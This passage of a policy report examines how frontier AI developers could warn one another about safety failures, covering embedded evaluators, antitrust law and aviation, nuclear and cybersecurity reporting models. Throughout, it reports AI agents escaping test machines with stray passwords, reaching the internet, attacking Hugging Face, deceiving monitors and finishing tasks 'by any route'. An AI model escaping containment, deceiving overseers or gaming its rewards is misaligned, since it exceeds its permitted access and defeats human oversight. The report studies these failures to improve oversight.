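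Outside evaluators could also change a developer's incentives. In the invented example, the company benefits from silence partly because nobody outside it is likely to hear about the escape. If an evaluator would probably find and publish it anyway, keeping quiet no longer protects the company's reputation, and the company has more reason to warn others. This works only if the evaluator has enough access to find the failure and enough freedom to publish it.

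Anthropic began with Accenture, a consulting company. On 15 October it announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with the evaluator SecureBio and holding early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face. METR published reviews of parts of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November, but it was already doing such reviews before the pledge.

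Accenture's independence is open to question. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. METR is better placed than most to fund its own work because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August.

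OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out one of the agreements, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes limits on all four. The Mother Jones article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

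| Assessor | Work at OpenAI | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months examining whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI chooses which staff they may speak to, and can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| METR | Looks for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and plans to test its monitoring | The scope is narrower than METR proposed |
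| Transluce | Spends six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |
| Goodfire | Analyses the inner workings of models during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some |

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but concludes that the access provided does not meet Altman's pledge of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, made a similar criticism in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen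 its relationships with the assessors. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

The rules for conversations matter most to an employee who wants to report a failure. If someone who is not on the list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI has good reason to control access to its most sensitive secrets, but this rule could deter the employees an assessor most needs to hear from. OpenAI could exempt reports of safety failures and still require assessors to protect the details.

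Assessors also need enough time and staff. Mother Jones reports that the three researchers from METR and another non-profit who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total. They had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than that of human researchers. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such programmes may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if the company gives their findings little weight in its decisions.

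Even a well-staffed assessment can produce a late warning. Apollo plans to publish two reports on its four months at OpenAI. If it noticed an escape in the first week and had to wait until the end to publish, other developers wouldn't hear of it for more than three months, about as long as Google's breaches took to become public. OpenAI could avoid this delay by letting assessors send urgent findings to other developers' safety teams within days and save the full analysis for the public report.

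## Whether antitrust law stands in the way

Antitrust law stops competitors from cooperating in ways that harm customers, and a private warning from one frontier developer to another is a form of cooperation. Some people in the industry, including Meserole and Bloomberg's sources on model copying, say uncertainty about the law discourages sharing. However, US law allows most safety warnings. It is far stricter about agreements to delay a product, and most of the public argument in 2026 has been about those agreements.

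### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains somebody, so the Supreme Court has long held that the ban covers only unreasonable restraints. Holland & Knight explain that courts use two tests to decide which restraints are unreasonable.

Some agreements between competitors are illegal automatically, or "per se", including those to fix prices, rig bids, divide up a market or restrict output. A court does not ask whether such an agreement did any harm, and a good motive is no excuse. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees, even though higher fees might have got those defendants a better defence.

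Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Two companies that set up a joint laboratory to develop something neither could afford alone would have a good chance of passing this test. The choice of test often decides the case, and private plaintiffs who win can recover three times what they lost.

Safety is a weak defence under either test. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the government challenged a society rule that stopped engineers from discussing prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would cut corners, making buildings and bridges less safe. The Supreme Court rejected this defence. It held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so a court applying the rule of reason considers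 how an agreement affects competition, not whether competition is good for the industry.

Frontier developers who agreed to slow down would therefore struggle to defend themselves by showing that a slower race was safer. But the ruling doesn't prohibit a warning that leaves each company free to compete. The company that receives the warning can still launch any product at any time, and its customers may get a more reliable one.

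In another case that year, *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.*, the Supreme Court said that exchanges of information between competitors, even about prices, are not automatically illegal. Their legality depends largely on the structure of the industry and the nature of the information. An exchange is more suspicious when a few companies dominate the market, and when the information is recent and concerns one company's prices, output or plans. Frontier AI has few leading companies, so the content of a warning matters a great deal. Even a lawful exchange can be used as evidence of a secret agreement.

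### Five messages, from safest to riskiest

The developer whose agent escaped with a stray password could send its rivals several kinds of message about it.

| Message | Example | Antitrust risk in the US |
|---|---|---|
| An attack indicator | An outsider has found the same password and is using it from a particular internet address | Very low. It is technical and helps the recipient block an attack |
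| A failure and its fix | An agent used a stray password to leave its test machine, and clearing out old passwords prevents this | Low. It describes a weakness and a defence |
| The training method behind the failure | The full recipe for the rewards that taught the agent to finish its tasks by any route | Moderate. Companies compete partly through their training methods |
| A planned release date | The developer will launch the repaired agent on 3 March | High. Rivals can adjust their own plans |
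| An agreement that nobody releases until a fix exists | All six members of the Forum hold back their new agents until they have solved the problem | Highest. A court could treat it as an illegal restriction of output |

An analysis of the exemption debate on the legal site Mondaq supports most of this ranking. It compares incident reports, model vulnerabilities and defensive techniques to the cybersecurity information that companies already exchange, and treats discussions of capabilities, training investment and release timing as closer to violating antitrust law.

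The training method falls in the middle. Sharing it might help every company train safer agents, but six companies that routinely exchanged their methods would have less reason to look for better ones. A developer can usually avoid this problem by saying only that it rewarded the agent for finishing tasks, regardless of how the agent did so. That is enough for rivals to check their own training.

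Sharing a release date carries more antitrust risk, because a company that knows its rival won't launch anything before March can compete less hard until then. A safety team might have an innocent reason to mention the date, such as telling rivals how soon attackers will be able to study the model. The team could instead tell them when it plans to publish the flaw.

Of the five, only the agreement to wait prevents each company from making a decision for itself. Companies could argue that it is "ancillary", meaning it supports a legitimate joint project. *Mondaq's Collaborations In The Chemicals Industry* explains that US courts distinguish such restraints from "naked" ones, which serve no legitimate collaboration. Companies could defend a short, joint embargo on a jailbreak as part of coordinated disclosure. An agreement to withhold whole products indefinitely would be much harder to defend.

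However, if one developer warns its rivals on Monday and three of them postpone their launches by Friday, they have broken no law as long as each decided on its own. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough by itself to support a conspiracy claim. A plaintiff would still point to Monday's warning as the moment the companies agreed. The safest course is for the sender to leave launch plans out of the warning and for each recipient to record its own reasons for any delay.

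Excluding companies can also raise antitrust problems. The Mondaq analysis advises collaborating companies to consider whether their arrangement shuts others out. A developer outside the Forum might complain if members received fixes that it needed to compete. Antitrust law is therefore a reason to send serious warnings to more companies, even if the members would prefer a small group.

### Guidance that companies can rely on

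The most useful official guidance is an April 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law. The agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. This information includes threat signatures and defensive measures, but not prices, customers or strategic plans. A notice about stray passwords is close to the kind of sharing the agencies described. A notice that a model deceives its evaluators is less clearly covered, because it may not involve a threat to a computer system.

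Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said on 17 September 2026 that the administration was considering whether to update the statement for AI, according to the Argentine newspaper Perfil. An update that named escapes, jailbreaks and deceptive behaviour would remove much of the doubt about the first two messages in the table.

Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which they describe a proposed plan and the department replies with a letter stating whether it currently intends to sue. In 2000, for example, the department told the Electric Power Research Institute that it did not intend to challenge a plan for energy companies to exchange information about cyber threats. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions.

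These letters have limits. The Justice Department reviews only proposed conduct, so the Forum could not get approval for exchanges already under way, though it could ask about admitting new companies or adding a category for containment failures. The Department can later change its position, and a letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. The process can also take months, but during the COVID-19 pandemic the agencies promised to answer urgent requests within seven days. A similar promise for AI safety would make the letters far more useful after an incident.

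In December 2024, the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, issued in 2000. According to *Mondaq's FTC and DOJ Request Public Comments*, officials thought the guidelines no longer reflected modern business or recent court decisions. They had no replacement ready and told companies to consult the statutes and case law. The Forum's members signed their sharing agreement three months later.

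Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, said the withdrawal had "left millions of businesses in the dark", according to an FTC announcement. In February 2026 the two agencies asked the public what new guidance should cover, including whether it should address information sharing, and took comments until 24 April. The agencies were still working on the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and had published no replacement by early December.

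The withdrawal probably took less protection from frontier developers than from smaller companies. Under the old guidelines, the agencies would not normally challenge a collaboration whose members together held 20% of the market or less, and the Forum's members together almost certainly held more than that. They lost the guidelines' explanation of how the agencies assess information exchanges, but could still use the 2014 statement for technical threats.

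### An exemption that keeps expiring

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies stronger protection than any guidance. It exempts them from antitrust law when they exchange "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes. The exemption binds private plaintiffs and state officials, who can disregard a policy statement. It does not cover price-fixing or the exchange of future competitive plans.

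The Act defines threat indicators to include security vulnerabilities and methods of defeating a security control. A warning that agents were using stolen credentials to break into other companies' systems would therefore have a good claim to protection, but a warning that a chatbot explains how to grow a dangerous virus would not. The Act has much the same gap as the CVE catalogue.

Congress originally gave the Act ten years. It has since let the law lapse twice, according to *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026). DiMolfetta reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026) that the latest stopgap keeps the Act's protections in place only until 11 December 2026.

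Section 1706 of the House version of the annual defence bill would give the Act a longer extension, through 2035, and add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. In November, 35 business associations asked Congress to keep that section, arguing that the speed of sharing depends on legal certainty. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate homeland security committee, has insisted that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

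On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took the first procedural step towards a vote on a package that would fund the government and might include the defence bill. Richman (2026) reports in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* that negotiators were still working on the text with eight days left.

If the Act lapses again, a warning that qualified for the exemption on 11 December might not qualify the next day. The lapse alone would not make sending it illegal, because a court would still apply the rule of reason and the agencies' 2014 statement would still favour sharing it. But a company's lawyers might want to review it again, and temporary extensions mean they may have to do so every few months.

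### The argument over an exemption for AI

Amodei's September essay proposes three steps for AI, and only the first, embedded evaluators, requires no coordination between competitors. In the second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits. They might agree, for instance, that a model able to break into computers at a certain rate must pass certain safety tests before its developer trains it further. Holland & Knight notes that Amodei also suggested limits on computing power, training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. The third step would extend coordination to other countries.

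Amodei acknowledged that parts of this might be illegal. He asked the government to mediate the companies' discussions or to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to *CBS News' Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

There is a good case for a waiver. Developers may have only days to respond to a dangerous failure, and under existing law they cannot be sure in advance how a court would classify a joint response. Guidance would protect them from the agencies that issued it but not from customers suing for triple damages. Congress already accepted the principle of a waiver in the 2015 Act. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act also requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to actual losses if the partners notify the agencies. Holland & Knight considers such protections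 only partial, and notifying the agencies would not turn a plain agreement to slow down into joint research.

The Justice Department and the FTC can promise not to sue, but only Congress can create an exemption that binds everyone else. If Amodei wants a "waiver" that also protects against private lawsuits, Congress would have to pass a law.

Ferguson is the most prominent opponent. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said in September, meaning that the leading companies would use the two together to keep out competitors. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he also questioned whether companies asking for both were sincere about safety. His argument about competition has some force even if they are sincere. Established developers can afford to comply with new rules, and an exemption might let them agree on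 standards that suit their own methods. A newcomer would face the rules without having had a say in them.

Two officials from the previous administration reached a similar conclusion. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, argued that existing laws already deal with dangerous or defective products. Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that companies don't need to coordinate to make their products safe, and that legitimate work on safety and security needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it. On this view, a company that believes its model is dangerous should hold it back, whatever its rivals do. Hanley and Rao (2026) go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and call the request for an exemption a ruse.

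The critics have some historical support. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the leading American carmakers of using a joint programme for sharing pollution-control technology to delay installing it. The department alleged that they had agreed not to get ahead of one another. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing. An exemption for AI safety could protect the same kind of conduct if Congress drafted it loosely.

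Kanter's argument is stronger for warnings, where the law is already permissive, than for a slowdown. A developer that stops alone may lose its customers to a rival whose model is just as dangerous, which is the problem Amodei wants to solve. But a legislature or regulator could impose the same limit on every developer, so the companies would not need to settle the terms among themselves.

Woodward seems to hold a middle position, that existing law leaves room for safety work and officials can explain its limits. He promised a meeting to any frontier developer that had a concern. His predecessor, Omeed Assefi, was slightly firmer in April. In *Semafor's DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026), he said the division was monitoring collaboration in AI and wanted to stop any that was unlawful, but was open to new approaches.

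Most of the antitrust specialists who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in November also preferred guidance to an exemption. The question, in the *U.S. Chamber of Commerce's AI & Antitrust* (2026), was about companies that slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, which is legally much riskier than sharing warnings. Several respondents suggested business review letters. One opposed weighing safety benefits against harm to competition, partly because *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids it, and feared that agencies would then have to consider every other social goal too. At least one would accept an exemption. The Chamber published no count of the answers, so they show a range of expert opinion but not how common each view is.

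Officials can issue guidance quickly and correct it as the technology changes. An exemption is better at stopping private lawsuits, but it takes longer and may be hard to remove. For warnings, Congress could get much of the benefit of both by extending the 2015 Act to a short list of technical safety information, such as escapes, jailbreaks and their fixes, and expressly excluding release dates and limits on development. This would give safety teams the protection they need to share warnings, though it would not allow the coordinated slowdown Amodei wants. Ferguson would also have less reason to fear that the exemption would protect established developers from competition.

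### The European position

Article 101 of the EU's main treaty bans agreements and "concerted practices" (coordination that stops short of an agreement) that restrict competition. *Mayer Brown's Antitrust At Scale* (2026), writing about pricing software, notes that the European Commission can pursue companies for exchanging information without proving a formal agreement. A single private message giving a rival a planned release date could therefore be a problem, even if the rival never replied.

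Article 101 allows cooperation that promotes technical progress if customers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are necessary, and enough competition remains. This gives safety work a clearer route to approval than *Professional Engineers* does, but the companies must prove they meet all the conditions.

In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. The carmakers did this in technical meetings, and the Commission did not object to some of their other work there, such as standardizing the shape of a tank's filler neck. By analogy, frontier developers could discuss how to stop agents from using passwords they come across, but could not agree that none of them would build stronger containment than the others.

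### Whether the law has slowed any warning

Little in the 2026 cases suggests that antitrust law caused the delays. Most of the delay usually came before the developer knew about the failure, and OpenAI's late notice about the Medicare breach went to a government agency, not a competitor. Google could have published an account of its three breaches without obvious antitrust risk, since the Sherman Act does not stop a company from describing its own failure. The law matters mainly for private notices between developers, and the dates of those notices are not public.

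The Forum's members have been sharing information under their agreement since 2025, which is further evidence that antitrust law permits a working channel. But the law did account for some of the 20 months they needed to reach that agreement. That delay should mostly be a one-off, unless the Forum wants to cover new subjects or admit new companies.

Developers have also made little use of the help offered to them. Woodward said on 17 September that no laboratory had asked his office for a meeting. This suggests that antitrust law was not an urgent obstacle to their safety work, although a company might also stay away to avoid drawing the enforcers' attention. Lehane had already said that OpenAI needed no waiver for its joint safety work. Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate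 suggests.

Woodward's remark was soon out of date. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by 7 October, AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about an exemption. But they wanted a broad one that would let them coordinate a slowdown, so their request is little evidence of whether they feel free to warn one another about a failure.

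The risk of private lawsuits is harder to rule out, because a supportive official cannot prevent them. On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They allege that Amodei's rivals joined an illegal agreement on 12 September by publicly endorsing his proposals, and they accuse the companies of trying to "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". They also claim that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable.

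The suit challenges the alleged slowdown, not the sharing of warnings. According to *Fortune's Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption.

The plaintiffs will have to show that a set of public statements amounted to an agreement. The companies can reply that supporting a proposal is not the same as promising to carry it out, and that Amodei said some of it would need the government's help. A developer that slowed down could also argue that it did so for its own reasons. OpenAI, for example, paused some training after the attack on Hugging Face. The plaintiffs would also need to prove what they had lost, which means estimating how much better their chatbots would otherwise have become.

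The case was still at an early stage in the latest reports. SpaceXAI tried to separate the claims against it from the rest of the case and relied on an arbitration clause. The plaintiffs opposed both efforts in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November the judge had refused to separate SpaceXAI from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling did not decide whether the companies had made an illegal agreement.

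Even a weak lawsuit could make developers more cautious about warning one another. If the case goes ahead, the plaintiffs may demand the companies' messages to one another as evidence of an agreement, and these could include a confidential notice about an escaped agent. A court can limit who sees such documents, but a company's lawyers may still prefer that the safety team write less. An antitrust exemption would protect a developer only from antitrust claims, though, and in the earlier invented example even full protection from lawsuits did not persuade the developer to speak.

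## How aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity pass on warnings

Aviation and nuclear power each have a body that warns other companies about one company's failure. Both date from the 1970s, when a fatal air crash and a reactor meltdown each followed an almost identical near miss at another company. Cybersecurity has dozens of such bodies, but there is much less evidence that companies tell them about their own failures.

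### Aviation's neutral recipient

In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood air traffic control and narrowly missed a mountain near Dulles airport, outside Washington. Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. *Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Hooey, 2021) recounts that the United pilots had told their company, but there was no system for telling other airlines. An account published by AOPA, an association of American pilots and aircraft owners, adds that the airline had told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which did not know what to do with the information.

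The FAA set up its own reporting programme in 1975. After six months it had received no reports. The pilots' union said that reports could not go to the FAA, which could punish pilots, and suggested sending them to NASA, which had no such power. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976, and the FAA helps to pay for it.

Suppose a pilot mistakes a closed strip of pavement for a taxiway but stops in time. The warning then travels in five steps:

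1. The pilot describes the event on a form and sends it to NASA.
2. Two analysts, who have worked as pilots, controllers or mechanics, read it within five working days. They may phone the pilot for details, and they combine it with any other reports of the same event.
3. If the hazard could affect others, they send an alert to whoever can fix it, without naming the pilot or the airline.
4. NASA returns the part of the form that carries the pilot's name, as proof that the pilot reported, and destroys the original report.
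5. An anonymous version may go into a public database, and the most instructive cases appear in a monthly newsletter.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* gives a similar example from Los Angeles. After an alert, the airport said it would repaint, enlarge and move a cross marking pavement that aircraft should not use. ASRS could not have ordered this, because it has no authority to correct problems itself.

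FAA rules bar the agency from using a report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. The FAA also waives fines and licence suspensions for pilots who broke a rule inadvertently, have no violation on record from the previous five years, and reported within ten days of when they knew or should have known of the violation. The waiver gives pilots a reason to report quickly, though the FAA can still find that they broke the rule.

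By the end of 2023, ASRS had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alerts, or one for every 278 reports. Over the last ten of those years, the ratio was closer to one in 600. Most reports never lead to an alert, but researchers can still use them to look for patterns.

These figures show that aviation workers trust the system and that at least some alerts lead to repairs, but not how many accidents the alerts prevented. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* cautions that counts of voluntary reports are a poor guide to how common a hazard is. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, presumably because the pandemic grounded so many flights. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and collision-warning equipment have also improved, so nobody can say how much of the gain is due to ASRS.

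### Nuclear power's inspectors

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water and cut its emergency cooling. They realised their mistake after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, urged the company to send its other customers clearer instructions. The company had not done so by March 1979, when a valve stuck open on another of its reactors, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there made the same mistake, and about half of the reactor's core melted.

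The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of that year, and every US company that runs a commercial reactor belongs to it. Members send INPO reports of breakdowns and errors. Its engineers pick out the events that could happen elsewhere and notify every plant. The most serious notices include recommendations that plants have to respond to.

About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team of inspectors, some of whom work for other power companies. Among other things, they check whether the plant has carried out the recommendations. ASRS has no equivalent step.

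The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) rates each plant and presents the ratings to its members' chief executives in private. It cannot fine anyone, but an executive with a badly run plant has to face the other chief executives, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums. In 1987 the government regulator shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where operators had slept on duty. INPO's president took his own criticisms to the owner's board, and the company's chief executive soon retired.

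The public sees little of this. INPO voluntarily gives some of its reports to the regulator, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the regulator could withhold them from a campaign group. Members can be frank with INPO partly because outsiders cannot read what they write.

The average US reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year around 1980, and fewer than one by the late 1990s. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) tracked this measure and pressed plants to improve it, so it probably contributed to the decline. But the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and plants replaced faulty equipment. Every plant belonged to INPO, so we can't isolate its effect by comparing members with non-members.

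Even in this system, an operator can delay acting on a warning. In 2001 the regulator warned operators to look for cracks that can cause acid leaks, but the owner of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant persuaded it to allow a later inspection. In 2002 workers there found that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid.

### Cybersecurity's sharing centers

Since the late 1990s, American banks, power companies, water utilities and companies in other industries have set up information sharing and analysis centers, or ISACs. A bank that discovers new malicious software can send its ISAC the internet address that the software contacts. The ISAC's staff check the information and pass it to other members, who can block that address. The sender can attach a color label that limits who may see the notice, from red (named recipients only) to clear (anyone).

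According to INSA, a trade association for the intelligence and security industry, member firms generally don't share intellectual property, the losses they suffered or anything that could identify them if the data leaked. The information they do share may be enough to block an attacker, but it often won't show why the victim's defences failed.

Many ISAC members receive far more than they contribute, although ISACs seldom publish figures. The clearest numbers come from a similar scheme, the US government's automated feed of threat indicators. In 2018 about 190 organisations outside the federal government received indicators from it, but only six contributed any. This fits Gordon and colleagues' prediction that companies will hold back what they know if they can benefit from what others share.

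The imbalance does less harm than it might seem to, because a small water utility may have nothing new to report and sending it an alert costs almost nothing. The main harm comes when companies with important information keep it to themselves. In a 2021 survey reported in WaterISAC's *Resilience*, about 38% of participants from the water sector said a lack of know-how kept them from sharing, and 22% did not trust others to keep the information confidential. More than 30% saw no barriers. A simple form might therefore help as much as a stronger promise of confidentiality, at least among small organisations.

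A workshop supported by Harvard's Belfer Center considered whether computer security could copy aviation. According to the findings listed on the Shostack + Friends Blog, it concluded that companies were unlikely to cooperate fully under a voluntary regime and that investigators should keep fact-finding separate from fault-finding. The Belfer Center notes that the findings draw on participants' comments, so they are informed opinions rather than measurements.

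The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also turns reports into warnings. In November 2026 it released a new form that asks companies to describe attacks in standard terms, so that staff can spot connections between incidents and warn other likely targets, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). Most companies still report voluntarily. A 2022 law would require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within 72 hours, but more than four years later the rule to put it into effect was still under White House review.

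| | Aviation (ASRS) | Nuclear power (INPO) | Cybersecurity (ISACs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Individuals, such as pilots and mechanics | Companies that run reactors | Member companies |
| Who receives the report | NASA, which cannot punish them | A body that the industry runs | A center for each industry |
| What protects the sender | Anonymity and a limited waiver of penalties | Secrecy from the public | Confidentiality, and some legal protection |
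| What makes recipients act | Mostly goodwill, and sometimes the FAA | Inspections, ratings and insurance | Their own interest in blocking attacks |

### How well the comparison fits

Airlines fly the same few types of aircraft to the same airports, often for decades, so an alert about a confusing taxiway is useful to every airline that uses the airport until the taxiway is repainted. A warning about a particular jailbreak can be out of date as soon as a developer updates its model. But many of the 2026 failures involved things that change more slowly than models, such as network connections, leftover passwords and the test environments that outside firms supply. Irregular tested models for four developers, so a problem in its environments could affect several of them, somewhat as a problem at an airport affects the airlines that share it. Aviation-style alerts would therefore suit containment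 failures better than flaws in a single model.

Nuclear companies had less to lose by being frank. In 1979 most were regional monopolies, so a neighbour that learned of their mistakes could not take their customers. They also feared that another meltdown anywhere would turn the public against every plant. Frontier developers may share that fear, but they compete for the same customers. INPO survived after several states opened their electricity markets to competition in the 1990s. This suggests that competition need not destroy an established system for sharing warnings, though building one among rivals may be harder.

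Commercial secrets are also a bigger problem in AI. A pilot who reports a badly painted marking reveals nothing about the airline's business, but a developer that explains why its model learned to deceive its monitors may have to reveal how it trained the model. The problem is smaller for containment failures, such as the password case.

Anonymity works much less well in a small industry. NASA can hide one pilot among many thousands, but six developers could often guess which of them had sent a report. INPO doesn't rely on anonymity. Its members know how each other's plants perform and keep that information from the public. A system for frontier developers could not reliably hide who had sent a report, so it would probably have to work much as INPO does and protect companies from the report's misuse.

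ISACs are the weakest template for sharing AI safety failures, even though US policy has so far favoured them. Their members mostly warn one another about attacks by outsiders, but the failures AI companies find hardest to share are those in which their own model was the attacker.

Aviation also differs from AI in who can report. A pilot can write to NASA without asking the airline, but engineers at an AI developer who sent details of an escape to an outside body might break a confidentiality agreement, and SB 53's whistleblower rules would probably not protect them. Reports from employees would give a warning body a second source when companies kept quiet, but the employees would need new legal protection.

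### From one report to an alert

Frontier AI has no body that takes a confidential report from any developer and must then warn all the others. The AI Office and Cal OES receive reports but do not have to pass them on, and the Frontier Model Forum shares information only among its six members. The Forum has pointed to aviation and nuclear energy as industries to learn from, but its May brief does not describe how either industry's system works.

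Within a few days, such a body could handle the case of the agent that used a stray password. The developer would send it a short report of the escape on Monday morning, even if the cause was still unknown. An analyst would phone with questions the same day. NASA's five working days would be too slow, since developers may run more tests in that time.

On Tuesday the body would alert every frontier developer and testing firm, including those outside the Forum. The alert would leave out the developer's name and ask recipients to clear stored passwords from their test machines and search their logs for agents that had used one. Within a week, each recipient would report whether it had checked, what it had found and what it had changed. Embedded evaluators could later verify the answers, much as INPO's inspectors do. The body could also publish the kind of annual figures that the Forum has not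 provided.

The FAA's ten-day rule could be adapted to speed up the first step. A regulator would promise not to use a report against a developer if the developer sent it within ten days of when it knew, or should have known, about the failure. A company could not gain time by not checking its logs, because the ten days would start when it should have known. Some OpenAI staff noticed around 26 May 2026 that agents had reached the internet, so the ten days would have ended around 5 June, five weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The rule would have helped only if those staff had recognised the activity as worth reporting, which a list of examples might have made more likely.

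Immunity could also reward carelessness. A developer might let its agents escape repeatedly and report each escape to avoid a penalty. The FAA prevents this by refusing the waiver to anyone with a recent violation, but under such a rule, a company that runs millions of tests could soon lose its protection permanently and stop reporting. Protecting only the first report of each type of failure, and requiring the developer to fix the cause, might work better. Like ASRS, the scheme would exclude crimes and serious accidents, and victims could still sue using evidence other than the report.

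However, a regulator's promise would not bind private plaintiffs. ASRS largely avoids this problem by destroying its records of who reported, but a body that checked whether developers had fixed their failures would have to keep such records. Congress would have to decide whether courts could order the body to hand over its files.

### Proposals in the United States

The best-known official proposal is the AI information sharing and analysis center, or AI-ISAC, in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan assigns the Department of Homeland Security to create it with the Commerce Department's AI institute and the White House's cyber office. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an industry. On 3 February 2026, Nick Andersen of CISA said that a draft memo on setting it up was circulating among the agencies, but Nextgov/FCW's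 *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that he knew of no completion date. A separate, private organisation in Florida has used the same name since October 2025, according to EIN Presswire's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches* (2025).

Existing centers could do some of the work, as IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* proposes. That would save time, since their members already have working channels. But the Action Plan describes the AI-ISAC's purpose as sharing information about AI security threats with critical infrastructure. Unless officials widen that purpose, the AI-ISAC might warn a hospital about an AI-assisted attack without telling AI developers that a rival's agent had escaped. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that the administration's approach relies on voluntary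 cooperation made possible by the 2015 cybersecurity law, which may soon lapse.

Other federal projects cover related problems. In July 2026 the White House set up a group through which AI developers and essential services can share software vulnerabilities found by AI, according to Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, which checks such findings, removes duplicates and helps distribute fixes. Gold Eagle shows that the government can set up a central relay quickly, but neither project's stated purpose covers a model's own misconduct. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argues for another body, an AI threat fusion center.

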